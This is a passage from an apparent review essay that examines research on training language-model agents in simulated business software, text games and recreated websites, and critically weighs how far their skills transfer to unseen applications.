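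Mehta and colleagues write that the Toolathlon gains were broadest in categories that share the structure of CoreCraft tasks, such as retrieving data in several steps. This claim has a similar gap, because the table of categories gives scores only for the trained model. It scored 37.8% in data analysis and finance, 30.3% in e-commerce and 8.3% in Notion, a note-taking and project application. A high score may mean that training helped or that GLM 4.6 was already good at such tasks. Some categories are also very small. Notion has four tasks, and its 8.3% is one success in twelve tries.

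Format learning may account for part of the improvement. GLM 4.6 already got 91% of BFCL's parallel calls right, so it had little left to learn about syntax, but it may have learned when to stop. After training on CoreCraft, its average Toolathlon attempt grew from 27.9 turns to 33.2, whereas the BabyAI training described earlier shortened attempts. Mehta and colleagues interpret the extra turns as more thorough exploration and checking. Comparing successful and failed attempts would help show whether the extra turns were useful.

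The paper's best evidence for general skill is a set of paired attempts in which the original and trained models face the same task. In one, the agent has to find orders that a customer placed within 30 days after opening a support ticket. The original model compared the dates inconsistently, while the trained one filtered out the earlier orders and applied the 30-day window correctly. That skill would be useful in almost any business application. But these are selected examples, all from CoreCraft, and the paper doesn't report how often each improvement occurred.

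### A thousand generated environments

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,000 small environments, rather than building one company with the help of experts. GPT-5 started from the names of 100 popular websites. For each environment, it described the application and wrote ten tasks that users might want done. It then designed a database to support those tasks, filled it with sample records, wrote the tools, and wrote code to check the outcome. When a component crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again.

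The environments average 35 tools each, more than CoreCraft has, but only 129 records. They cost about $57 per hundred. GPT-5.1 checked a sample of 100 environments, found bugs in 74 of them, and classified 14% of the tasks as blocked by those bugs.

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train three sizes of Qwen3 on 3,315 tasks in 526 of the environments. GPT-5 judged each attempt with the help of the checking code, and any malformed tool call ended the attempt with a reward of −1. They then tested the models on BFCL, all three parts of τ²-Bench, and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services for tasks such as navigation and financial analysis.

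| Test | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, overall | 54.92 → 64.50 | 53.83 → 65.94 | 61.25 → 70.18 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 19.96 → 30.26 | 34.43 → 41.23 | 65.35 → 63.60 |
| τ²-Bench Airline | 21.00 → 19.00 | 26.50 → 38.50 | 27.00 → 31.50 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 9.43 → 16.45 | 18.42 → 23.47 | 12.28 → 17.76 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.15 → 6.70 | 6.70 → 11.17 | 8.38 → 12.29 |

Most scores rose. The telecom gains are the most interesting, because they appear at every model size and the training environments contained no customer conversations. The MCP-Universe gains come from a small number of tasks. If the test had 179 tasks, which fits the percentages, the smallest model went from 11 successes to 12 and the middle one from 12 to 20.

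The gains are largest on BFCL, and much of the improvement seems to come from learning the format. Before training, the 8B model solved 53.6% of the tasks that need the fewest calls but 60.0% of those in the middle group. A model that does worse on the easiest tasks is probably making formatting mistakes. After training, it solved 80.3% of the easiest tasks and 75.3% of the middle group, but its score on the hardest group rose only from 43.9% to 45.0%. Its score on BFCL's hallucination tests fell from 76.42% to 70.80%. Wang and colleagues suspect that their format reward caused this decline, because it encourages the model to call a tool even when it should decline to.

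One of their comparisons complicates this explanation. They trained further copies of each model on the same tasks with the same tools, but GPT-5 generated the tools' responses instead of real code and a database. If practice in calling tools were enough, these copies should have gained about as much on BFCL. The 14B copy gained 6.4 points, compared with 8.9 with real code and a database, but the 8B copy lost 1.3 points, compared with a gain of 12.1. On τ²-Bench Retail, the 14B copy fell from 65.35% to 48.90%. This comparison is closer to an ablation of environment quality than anything in the CoreCraft study. It suggests that an agent learns more when the software it practises on responds consistently, but it doesn't test whether experts need to write the tasks.

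Wang and colleagues also tested models trained on EnvScaler, another team's catalogue of 191 generated environments. The 8B version scored 49.56% in retail, better than theirs, but its overall BFCL score was only 36.83%, far below the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues think EnvScaler's tasks may overlap with those of τ²-Bench, because its makers started from existing task sets. Testing only in retail would have made EnvScaler look like the better choice and missed the drop on BFCL.

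*MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Salesforce for running this kind of training. In one demonstration that the software works, this second team later trained the model gpt-oss-20b on the same 3,315 tasks, and its success rate on them rose from about 48% to about 55%. Its average response grew from 1,000 tokens to more than 5,000, which the team attributes to the agent examining each application more carefully before acting. They report no outside benchmark for the trained model, so the demonstration offers no evidence of transfer.

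### Training on the tools a company already has

A company might not need transfer if it could train an agent on its own software. *EnterpriseLab* (Agarwal, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Fujitsu Research, describes a system for doing this. The system reads the descriptions of a company's tools and links two tools whenever the output of one can serve as input to the other. It then follows these links to find sequences of calls that work, and GPT-4o writes a request to match each sequence. The paper's example company has more than 140 tools across 15 applications, including GitLab for code, Zammad for support tickets and Frappe HR for staff records.

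The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a version of GRPO and tested it on their own simulated company and three existing benchmarks. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | After training |
|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena (their own company) | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| EnterpriseBench | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| CRMArena | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| τ-Bench | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Agarwal and colleagues present the last three results as evidence that the approach adapts to diverse environments. It does, but they generated separate training tasks for each benchmark (700 for EnterpriseBench, 600 for CRMArena and 600 for τ-Bench), so none of these is a held-out application. Like CoreCraft's own test tasks, these benchmarks measure performance on new tasks in software the agent trained on.

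Another of their experiments does bear on transfer. They altered 30% of the tools in EnterpriseBench, by changing the data or call format or by adding new tools. The trained agent's score fell from 0.50 to 0.43. Training on 200 more trajectories from the altered version raised it to 0.48, recovering most of the loss. It is unclear how much of the drop came from habits the agent had learned on the original tools, because there is no score for the untrained model on the altered tools, and it might have dropped as well.

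The same paper includes two models that other developers had trained on large collections of tool calls. ToolACE, trained on 26,000 examples, scored 0.10 on CRMArena and 0.15 on τ-Bench. xLAM-2-70B, trained on 60,000, scored 0.12 and 0.17. Both models did worse on these benchmarks than the untrained Qwen3-8B. Broad training evidently didn't guarantee transfer, but the two models started from versions of Llama rather than Qwen, and Agarwal and colleagues ran every model in the same prompt format, which may not have suited these two.

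### One expert-built company against a thousand generated ones

The CoreCraft and Agent World Model studies both used BFCL and τ²-Bench Retail as tests. On BFCL, training in Agent World Model's generated environments raised overall scores by 8.9 to 12.1 points, while training in CoreCraft raised scores in two categories by 2.0 and 4.5 points. But GLM 4.6, the model trained in CoreCraft, started above 90% in both categories and could not have gained more than nine points in either. It still eliminated half of its errors in the parallel category.

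In retail, the comparison with GLM 4.6 depends on the Qwen3 model. The 4B model gained 10.3 points and the 8B model 6.8, similar to GLM 4.6's 7.4. The 14B model, whose starting score of 65.35% is closest to GLM 4.6's 68.7%, lost 1.75 points. That loss is only weak evidence in favour of the expert-built company, because it amounts to eight fewer successes over four runs, well within the range of chance. The 14B model also trained for only 32 steps, while the smaller ones trained for up to 96.

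The studies differ in too many other ways for a fair ranking. GLM 4.6 is about 25 times the size of the largest Qwen3 model. It trained for one pass through its tasks, while the smaller Qwen3 models trained for up to about 1.9 passes. Wang and colleagues used a corrected version of τ²-Bench and required agents to find and call every tool through two general-purpose functions. This requirement may have lowered the untrained models' scores and left them more room to improve by learning the format.

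These results show no clear advantage for expert-designed environments over a variety of generated ones. Toolathlon can't be used to compare the two approaches because only GLM 4.6 was tested on it. Wang and colleagues have released their environments, so Surge AI could train a second copy of GLM 4.6 on as many generated tasks as it used from CoreCraft, with 16 attempts at each, and test it on the same three benchmarks. That copy would also be the control model that the CoreCraft study lacks.

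## Training in one environment and testing in the others

Two studies from 2026 have the controls that the CoreCraft study lacks. In each, researchers trained copies of small models in different environments and tested every copy in all the environments. These were text games, simulated rooms and a simulated shop.

Xi and colleagues used five environments, including the WebShop store and the BabyAI grid world described earlier. The other three are SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft; and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO, in one environment at a time, and averaged each test score over eight attempts per task.

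The smaller model gained an average of 50.7 points in the environment where it trained, and the larger one gained 41.5. In the other four environments, they gained only 3.3 and 3.4 points on average. The table gives the 7B model's score before training and the changes afterward, with the change in the training environment in brackets.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
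|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | (+57.9) | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | (+14.9) | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | (+47.3) | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | (+65.4) | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | (+21.8) |

Fifteen of the twenty changes outside the brackets are gains, but more than 60% of the total gain comes from tests in BabyAI. Without those tests, the average change is +1.7 points. Training carried over much better to new tasks in the same environment than to new environments. Training on only the easier WebShop tasks raised the 7B model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

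The test sets have between 90 and 400 tasks, and Xi and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so a change of two or three points is weak evidence of a real effect. In WebShop, which has 200 test tasks, the standard error of a difference is at most 5 points. Scores there rose by 18.5 points after training on SearchQA and fell by 18.3 after training on BabyAI, and these changes are too large to come from the choice of test tasks.

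It is less certain that another training run would reproduce these results. The 3B model improved in WebShop after the same BabyAI training, and in six of the twenty pairs of environments, one model size improved while the other got worse. The conference version of the paper, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, replaces "weaker transfer" with "unstable transfer" in its abstract, and the new phrase describes the results better.

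### Why the test environment matters

At both model sizes, training in any other environment improved scores in BabyAI and TextCraft. In SearchQA it changed scores by only −1.8 to +2.2 points, and in ALFWorld by −9.8 to +9.9. Xi and colleagues' explanation is that BabyAI and TextCraft require little background knowledge, while SearchQA and ALFWorld accept only strictly valid actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so an agent used to other commands isn't told what it did wrong.

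That mechanism is plausible, but the researchers' own classification counts against it. They classify TextCraft and ALFWorld identically on all five properties, including strict validation and sparse rewards, yet training in other environments helped in one and not reliably in the other. The number of action types may matter more, since ALFWorld has thirteen and TextCraft has three.

How much an agent can learn in the test environment also limits transfer. Training directly on SearchQA raised the 7B model's score there by only 14.9 points. Training on WebShop raised it by 2.1 points, or 14% as much. In the other direction, training on SearchQA raised the model's WebShop score by 32% as much as training on WebShop did. In an example from the paper, the untrained agent pasted the whole request into WebShop's search bar and got irrelevant products, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched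 for the key details and found the right item. Picking out key details to search for looks like a general skill that an agent could also use to find a customer's record.

The fall in WebShop performance after BabyAI training remains unexplained. In a course report, two Stanford students, Liu and Sjoqvist, tested whether BabyAI's list of valid actions causes it. They trained the 3B model in BabyAI with and without the list. Both versions gained about 5 points in BabyAI and solved 1.3% of ALFWorld tasks, the same share as the untrained model. They conclude that the list is not the cause, but their test was too weak to establish that. They did not test the agents in WebShop, the fall there happened in the 7B model, and the untrained model's 1.3% in ALFWorld left almost no room for a fall.

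*Gym-V* (2026), a study of visual puzzles and games, gives a more general explanation for such losses. It attributes the largest losses it measured to a "default strategy" that works in the training environment but is wrong in the test environment. It also found that transfer was rarer and more fragile between games that, like most office tasks, take many turns.

### Training in a second environment

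Developers will usually want to add replicas to their catalogue over time, so it matters whether later training erases earlier skills, a loss researchers call forgetting. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model to convergence in one environment and then trained it further in another, for all twenty ordered pairs of environments.

Agents forgot little when they trained in a second environment, losing an average of 2.0 points in the first. The largest drop was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA. WebShop scores never fell by more than 1.4 points.

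However, training in the first environment did not help the agent much in the second. In Xi and colleagues' final results, sequential training scored lower than training in the second environment alone in fifteen of the twenty pairs, and 2.3 points lower on average across all twenty, although they write that it matches or exceeds it. The largest drop was in BabyAI, where the agent scored 75.6 after training in ALFWorld first and 88.8 after training only in BabyAI.

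Xi and colleagues also trained agents in two environments, one after the other. The average gain in unseen environments was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one. Individual results varied widely. Training in ALFWorld alone raised the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 72.9, and training in WebShop alone raised it to 79.2, but training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it to 49.7. Scores also varied with the order of training. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, compared with 25.0 for one trained in the reverse order. The researchers think starting with the easier environment helps, but the difference may also be luck, since it is between single runs.

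Training in WebShop reversed most of the damage. The agent that scored only 10.3 there after BabyAI training then reached 83.6, close to the 86.5 of an agent that had never trained in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues also trained the model in all five environments, both in sequence and mixed together, and the final scores were similar. These runs left no environment unseen, so they provide no evidence of transfer.

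### State richness and planning complexity

Liu and colleagues at Meta studied which properties of a training environment best preserve an agent's performance in other environments. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. They prepared two starting models from Llama-3.1 8B. The first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop and still almost always failed in SciWorld. The second had supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on recorded attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They repeated every experiment three times.

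They propose two properties:

- State information richness is the amount of information an agent has to process in order to choose its next action. The measure is the average number of characters in a state.
- Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions that depend on one another. The measure is the average number of steps in an attempt, with every failed attempt counted as 50 steps.

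To calculate both, they ran the fine-tuned starting model 128 times in each environment. The last column below is the average change in that model's success rate in the other three environments after reinforcement learning in one environment.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Average change elsewhere, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
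| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

All twelve scores behind these averages fell, so "stronger generalization" in this study mostly means a smaller loss. The paper's most striking example is SciWorld, whose tasks closely resemble ALFWorld's. Training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered it only to 13.0%. In all four environments, the agent sees a list of its permitted actions at every step, so the lack of such a list cannot explain these losses.

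Xi and colleagues mostly found gains, even for the same pair of environments. ALFWorld training raised their models' WebShop scores by 5.7 and 6.6 points, but lowered the score of the fine-tuned model discussed here by 7.8 points. The most likely reason is that this model had already been trained in WebShop. It probably had little left to gain from learning the format, whereas Xi and colleagues' untrained Qwen models could still learn the basics of acting in an environment.

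Liu and colleagues say that state richness and planning complexity correlate strongly with performance in other environments, but four environments are too few to establish that. The rank correlation is 0.4 for richness and 0.6 for planning complexity, where 1 is perfect agreement. A random ordering of four environments would match the richness ranking at least this well in nine of 24 cases, and the planning ranking in five of 24. Their argument relies more on the two properties combined, since WebShop is low in planning complexity and ALFWorld is low in richness. They call the evidence indicative, not conclusive.

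The measures are also crude. Liu and colleagues rewrote Sokoban's grid as a list of coordinates because the model could not learn from the usual layout. This lengthens each state without making the puzzle richer. Planning complexity largely reflects how often the starting model fails, because each failure counts as 50 steps. It ranks the four environments in the same order as their failure rates.

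Agents trained in SciWorld and Sokoban might also have lost less performance in other environments because they learned less in training. To check, the researchers trained them for longer, which roughly doubled their gains in the training environments, to about 42 points in SciWorld and 68 in Sokoban. The average loss elsewhere grew to 4.0 points for SciWorld and 4.7 for Sokoban. Both losses are still smaller than ALFWorld's. Sokoban's now equals WebShop's, although the WebShop agent had gained only 29 points in its own environment. Learning less therefore explains some of the original difference in losses, though probably not all of it.

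### Changing the states, the reasoning and the starting model

Liu and colleagues tested state richness directly by adding irrelevant text during training. The text mentioned objects such as a greasy bowl near the sink in ALFWorld, advertisements and unsuitable products in WebShop, and rubble beyond the walls in Sokoban.

Of fifteen scores in other environments, eleven were higher than after ordinary training, three were lower and one was unchanged. The average improvement was 2.8 points, and the largest was 9.8 points, in WebShop after Sokoban training. But fourteen of the fifteen scores were still below the starting model's, so the extra details mostly reduced how far training lowered the scores.

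The researchers consider this causal evidence for the effect of state richness. It is good evidence that the added text helped, but the text also varied at random. Testing the same amount of unchanging text would show whether the amount or the variety helped.

They also trained and tested agents that chose actions without first writing out their reasoning. After ALFWorld training, the fine-tuned model scored 1.0% in WebShop without reasoning and 30.5% with it. After Sokoban training, it scored 9.2% in ALFWorld without reasoning and 20.0% with it, even though the agent without reasoning had improved far more in Sokoban. In a few cases, mostly tests on Sokoban, agents scored higher without reasoning. The paper gives no scores for the starting models without reasoning, so some of the difference may come from removing reasoning during the test rather than from what the agent learned in training.

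Comparing the two starting models shows how supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, often called a warm-up, can affect success rates. The table gives them before and after reinforcement learning.

| Trained in → tested in | Without the warm-up | With the warm-up | Was the test environment in the warm-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban → WebShop | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% | Yes |
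| Sokoban → ALFWorld | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% | Yes |
| ALFWorld → WebShop | 34.4% → 15.2% | 38.3% → 30.5% | Yes |
| WebShop → ALFWorld | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% | Yes |
| WebShop → Sokoban | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% | No |
| ALFWorld → Sokoban | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% | No |

The warmed-up model's score later fell less in each environment that the warm-up covered. For training on ALFWorld and testing on WebShop, the paper gives different final scores elsewhere (10.8% and 17.8%), but the pattern is the same. The warm-up did not need good examples to have this effect, because its ALFWorld and WebShop trajectories came from the model itself and included failures. In Sokoban, which the warm-up left out, the warmed-up model lost 4 to 5 points, while the model without a warm-up lost nothing. Sokoban is the only environment that was strictly held out from the warmed-up model,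 so the evidence that a warm-up harms other skills comes from one puzzle with low scores.

The model without the warm-up lost more than half of its WebShop success, while Xi and colleagues' agents kept almost all of theirs. The model had trained in WebShop for only 20 steps, whereas those agents had trained to convergence. An agent may need a lot of practice in a replica before the skill survives later training.

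### From text games to tickets and customer records

None of these environments is business software. WebShop comes closest, but there the agent is a customer who can only search and click, with no records to correct and no company policy to follow. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 357 billion for the model trained in CoreCraft, and a larger model may rely less on habits specific to its training environment. Moving from a grid world to a shop also changes the work, the vocabulary and the form of the observations all at once, whereas a ticket tracker and a help desk have much in common.

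The studies provide little evidence about how the number of training environments affects transfer. Liu and colleagues trained in one environment at a time, and Xi and colleagues tested transfer after training in no more than two. With generated tool environments, Wang and colleagues found that training on ten severely harmed performance while training on a hundred improved it, and *Agent-World* (2026) reports gains as the number of environments increased to almost 2,000.

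Liu and colleagues conclude that realism is not a main factor because training in Sokoban preserved more skill than training in ALFWorld, but those two environments also differ in almost every other way. Mehta and colleagues take the opposite view, that realism is a main factor. Neither study varied realism on its own, and neither varied the depth of a replica, as Pandya and colleagues did in *Echoverse*.

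Some evidence from office work supports the idea that training on tasks that require complex planning helps agents in other environments. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 long office tasks, one of which took 42 tool calls. The training included no programming tasks, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending software, rose by 5.8 points. The researchers suggest that long tasks teach an agent to keep track of its goals and check its work. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and they did not train a second copy of the model on short tasks for comparison.

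We can only infer how these findings apply to a catalogue of ticketing and customer-records replicas. An agent trained on both should improve greatly in the replicas and much less in help-desk software it has never seen. The best guide to the size of the gain in unseen software may be the transfer from SearchQA to WebShop, because help-desk work also begins with a search. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's result on WebShop by 18.5 points and the 3B model's by 7.7. The agent could also get worse at using the unseen software if the replicas reward a habit that is wrong there, such as closing every ticket after one reply.

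The findings also suggest that training an agent to read a long ticket thread, look up the customer's contract and then choose a priority should preserve more of its skill in other environments than training it to change a single named field. Replica designers could also easily vary the irrelevant comments, notices and old tickets between attempts.

If the developer trains the agent on the ticket tracker first and the customer records later, the agent will probably lose only a few points on tickets, provided it practised there for long enough. Its help-desk score could rise or fall by much more, so the developer should test on the help desk after each addition to the catalogue. Supervised fine-tuning on both replicas beforehand would help protect the agent's skills with tickets and customer records, but could make it more likely to lose its existing skill with help desks or payroll systems.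 Adding attempts from such software to the fine-tuning data, even unsuccessful ones, might prevent this, but that software would then no longer count as held out.

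## Training on recreated websites, tested on sites left out

A recreated website is closer to office software than a text game is, because the agent works through pages, menus, filters and forms with a database behind them. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, trained two small language models on 97 recreated websites and tested them on other sites. In a separate experiment, they trained agents repeatedly inside a single recreated site.

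### How a coding agent rebuilds a site

Chae and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, acting as a coding agent, screenshots of a real website and told it to build a working version. It wrote the pages, the server code and a script for resetting the site, and filled a database with made-up records. Then it opened the site in a browser, compared it with the screenshots, wrote bug reports and fixed the bugs. Each site took an average of 83.5 minutes and cost an average of $3.60.

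The coding agent also wrote a library of Python functions that read the site's data directly, which makes the tasks checkable. For each site, a language model wrote about 50 requests, each with a short program that uses the library to find the right answer. One request for the copy of Apartments.com is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and minimum rent of the cheapest. The program runs the same search, and the verifier uses the listing it returns as the reference answer. If the program returns nothing, the task is impossible and the researchers can discard it.

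Four graduate students checked a sample of 30 tasks and judged 90% of the tasks doable, but only 76% of the verifiers correct. The verifiers were usually wrong because a reset had refilled the database with different random records, so the stored answer was out of date. This fault mostly makes a verifier reject correct attempts, which wastes data but doesn't reward the agent for false claims.

Chae and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B attempt the tasks, then used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on its own attempts that passed. Failed attempts have no effect in this method, unlike in GRPO.

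### Scores on the sites left out

WebArena-Lite, the first of the two tests, has five self-hosted sites: a shop, a content management system (CMS) for running a shop, a forum modelled on Reddit, the code-hosting application GitLab, and a map. The scores are consistent with a total of 165 tasks.

The other test, Online-Mind2Web, uses live public websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) assembled the test's 300 tasks on 136 sites. They threw out ambiguous tasks, tasks that no longer worked and sites with strong bot protection. Chae and colleagues had to drop another 80 tasks because the sites blocked their agents, which left 220.

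| Test | Tasks | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 46 | 3.77% → 4.35% | 0.00% → 4.35% |
| CMS | 35 | 6.67% → 20.00% | 2.86% → 17.14% |
| Forum | 21 | 4.17% → 23.81% | 9.52% → 19.05% |
| GitLab | 32 | 13.89% → 12.50% | 3.13% → 15.63% |
| Map | 31 | 14.29% → 16.13% | 3.23% → 12.90% |
| WebArena-Lite, all five | 165 | 7.88% → 13.94% | 3.03% → 12.73% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 220 | 13.18% → 20.45% | 11.36% → 24.55% |

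After training, Llama's successes on WebArena-Lite rose from 5 to 21 and Qwen's from 13 to 23. If we treat the scores before and after as independent, Llama's gain is about 3.3 standard errors and Qwen's about 1.8. The site-by-site scores are much weaker evidence. Llama's gain in the CMS is only five more successes. Qwen's scores before training don't fit the same task counts as the other columns, so its apparent loss in GitLab may not be real.

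After training, each model solved only two of the 46 shop tasks, which is odd because many of the recreated sites are shops, including copies of Target, Best Buy and GameStop. If the models had mainly learned how online shops work, the shop should have been among the sites where they improved most. Their gains on the CMS and the forum suggest that they learned something less specific to a site's subject, which could be general skill or format learning. Llama solved so few tasks before training that format learning probably explains a good part of its improvement. Chae and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the well-formed reasoning and actions in the successful attempts, but they have no control model.

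On Online-Mind2Web, a model called WebJudge-7B helped decide whether each attempt succeeded. Xue and colleagues found that this method agreed with human judges 87% of the time and gave all six agents lower scores than the humans did. Errors that affect trained and untrained models equally would shrink the measured gain rather than create one. The table above omits the breakdown by difficulty because its percentages fit 185 tasks instead of 220 and can't be reconciled with the totals.

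### Were the test sites really new?

Chae and colleagues write that they excluded every site that overlapped with the tests, but they do not list the exclusions. This hardly matters for WebArena-Lite, since its sites are self-hosted and the training list consists of public ones. It matters more for Online-Mind2Web, because the training sites and most of the test came from Mind2Web, an older collection of tasks on 137 websites.

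Of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, 225 derive from Mind2Web. The other 75 tasks can cover at most 75 of the benchmark's 136 sites, so at least 61 sites must come from Mind2Web. That leaves at most 76 of Mind2Web's 137 sites outside the benchmark, but the agents trained on 97. The training and test sites could still be separate if at least 21 of the sites the two benchmarks share were dropped from the test along with the blocked tasks, but nobody can check this without a list of sites.

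One comparison model suggests how much overlap could matter. The Agent Data Protocol (ADP) is a merged collection of web-agent datasets that includes Mind2Web. Llama trained on ADP solved 24.09% of Online-Mind2Web, one task fewer than the model trained on replicas, and Chae and colleagues attribute this close result to the overlap. The gap was wider on WebArena-Lite, where the ADP model solved 9.09% of tasks and the replica-trained model solved 12.73%. Until the site list is public, WebArena-Lite is the safer evidence that training on replicas carries over to unfamiliar sites, even though it has fewer tasks.

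### Practice inside one recreated site

In the other experiment, Chae and colleagues cloned sites from WebArena, the full benchmark behind WebArena-Lite, and trained a separate agent inside each clone. Each round of training added new tasks and new successful attempts. They compared these agents with ones trained using PAE, an earlier method in which an agent practises on the original site and a vision-language model judges its attempts.

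Performance rose with further rounds on all three kinds of site for which the paper shows results, and it rose more than PAE's, most clearly on the CMS and the shop. The paper presents these results only as curves, without scores. The description of the experiment doesn't state whether the final tests ran on the clone or on the original WebArena site, but the comparison with PAE and the remarks about a small gap between the two sites imply the original.

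If so, the experiment measures mastery of one site. An agent that memorises where the CMS keeps its sales reports will do better in that CMS, so a rising curve can't be evidence against app-specific habits. Mastery of one site may be all that matters to a company that wants an agent for its own ticket tracker. To find out about general skill, the researchers could have run the CMS agent on GitLab and the forum after every round, since they already had the test tasks. That would have shown whether mastering the CMS improved, worsened or didn't affect the agent's performance on the other sites.

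### Practice in the copy, work in the original

A company also needs to know how much worse an agent performs when it practises in a copy instead of the real product. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly on mini-apps, the small applications for ordering food, booking rides or using public services that run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat.

Their copies are much simpler than those of Chae and colleagues. A baseline agent first attempts a task in the real mini-app, and its screenshots go to a coding model whether or not it succeeded. The model writes a small web application for that one task, with a few wrong options beside the right one and code that awards points. For a beef burger without onions, for example, the code can give half the points for a burger in the cart and half for leaving out the onions. The model then writes a test that clicks through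 the correct steps. It has five tries to produce an application that passes. About 83% of the applications passed, and the researchers kept the last version of those that didn't.

The researchers started from a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model, already fine-tuned on recorded screens, and trained it with GRPO on 969 tasks. They trained one version in the live mini-apps, where a second model judged its attempts, and two others only in the copies. They then tested the agents on 149 new tasks, both in the live mini-apps, where human annotators judged the attempts, and in newly generated copies, where code checked them.

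| Training | Real mini-apps | New copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.91% (55 tasks) | 38.93% (58) |
| In the real mini-apps, model as judge | 40.94% (61) | 44.30% (66) |
| In copies, model as judge | 41.61% (62) | 47.65% (71) |
| In copies, code as verifier | 42.28% (63) | 48.99% (73) |

Cao and colleagues conclude that training in copies outperforms training in the originals, and suggest that slow networks, unstable apps and judging errors make the learning signal less reliable in the originals. But the difference is two tasks out of 149. If the two agents got different results on one task in five, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.6 points, so training in copies could be five points worse than training in the originals or eight points better. The gain of eight tasks over the untrained model is also only about 1.5 standard errors. The test showed no sign that practising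 in a copy is a handicap, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

The agent trained in copies, with code as the verifier, gained fifteen successes in new copies but only eight in the real mini-apps. The agent trained in the real mini-apps gained eight and six, respectively. The difference could be noise, but we would expect it if the first agent had partly learned the copies' common style, since one coding model built both the training and test copies. A developer who tested that agent only in new copies would have expected nearly twice the gain it made in the real mini-apps.

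The savings in time and money are much clearer. An action took 4.81 seconds in the real mini-apps and 0.42 seconds in the copies. Cao and colleagues estimate that 12,000 attempts in the real mini-apps would cost over $28,000, nearly all of it for renting devices. Generating all 1,118 copies cost $302.

However, these results don't establish that the agent can use unfamiliar software. The training and test tasks differ, but Cao and colleagues do not say whether the mini-apps also differ. Some test tasks may therefore be in applications whose copies the agent had already used.

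### Training on the live web

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on real websites instead of copies, using 292,092 tasks on 127,645 public sites. The agent sees the pages as screenshots and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. GPT-4o checks each attempt against a list of facts that the answer and the screenshots must support, and the agent learns by reinforcement from the attempts that pass.

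Bai and colleagues used a much stricter test than the others. It has 1,167 tasks, each on a different website, and they removed every training task on any of those sites. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 26.2% of the test tasks before training and 42.9% after. With so many tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so chance in the choice of tasks can't explain the 16.7-point gain. The trained score is slightly inflated, because Bai and colleagues report each run's highest score on the test set itself.

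To measure how much breadth contributed, Bai and colleagues removed a random half of the subject areas from the training tasks and kept the rest of the recipe the same. The narrower run peaked at 31.0%, compared with 34.5% for training on all areas. Repeated tasks don't explain the difference, because the agents made only about 36,000 attempts and even the narrower set had about 150,000 tasks. The result supports the argument that training on more varied subject areas helps, though the narrower run still achieved 4.8 points of the 8.3-point gain. They did only one such run, and they don't give separate scores for test sites in the removed areas, which would have shown how well the agent handled kinds of site that were missing from its training.

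Other changes to the training setup mattered at least as much as breadth. Drawing tasks at random, instead of favouring hard ones, raised the peak score from 34.5% to 38.2%. Lowering the limit on steps per attempt raised it to 42.9%. Before training, the model often got stuck repeating an action that had no effect on the page, and training greatly reduced this. An agent can learn to stop repeating such actions, which is useful in any application, without learning anything more about shops or airlines.

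The lower step limit may help only in this kind of work, which favours agents that find a fact and answer quickly. The same limit could discourage checking in an application where the agent should reopen a record to confirm that its change was saved, as in the earlier ticket-tracker example.

WebGym can't be ranked against the recreated websites because the models, training methods and tests all differ. Online-Mind2Web can't serve as a common held-out test because WebGym draws on its tasks. A fair comparison would train two copies of one model for the same number of attempts, one on live sites and the other on replicas of those sites, then test both on sites neither has seen.

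### Reading a public page and changing a company's record

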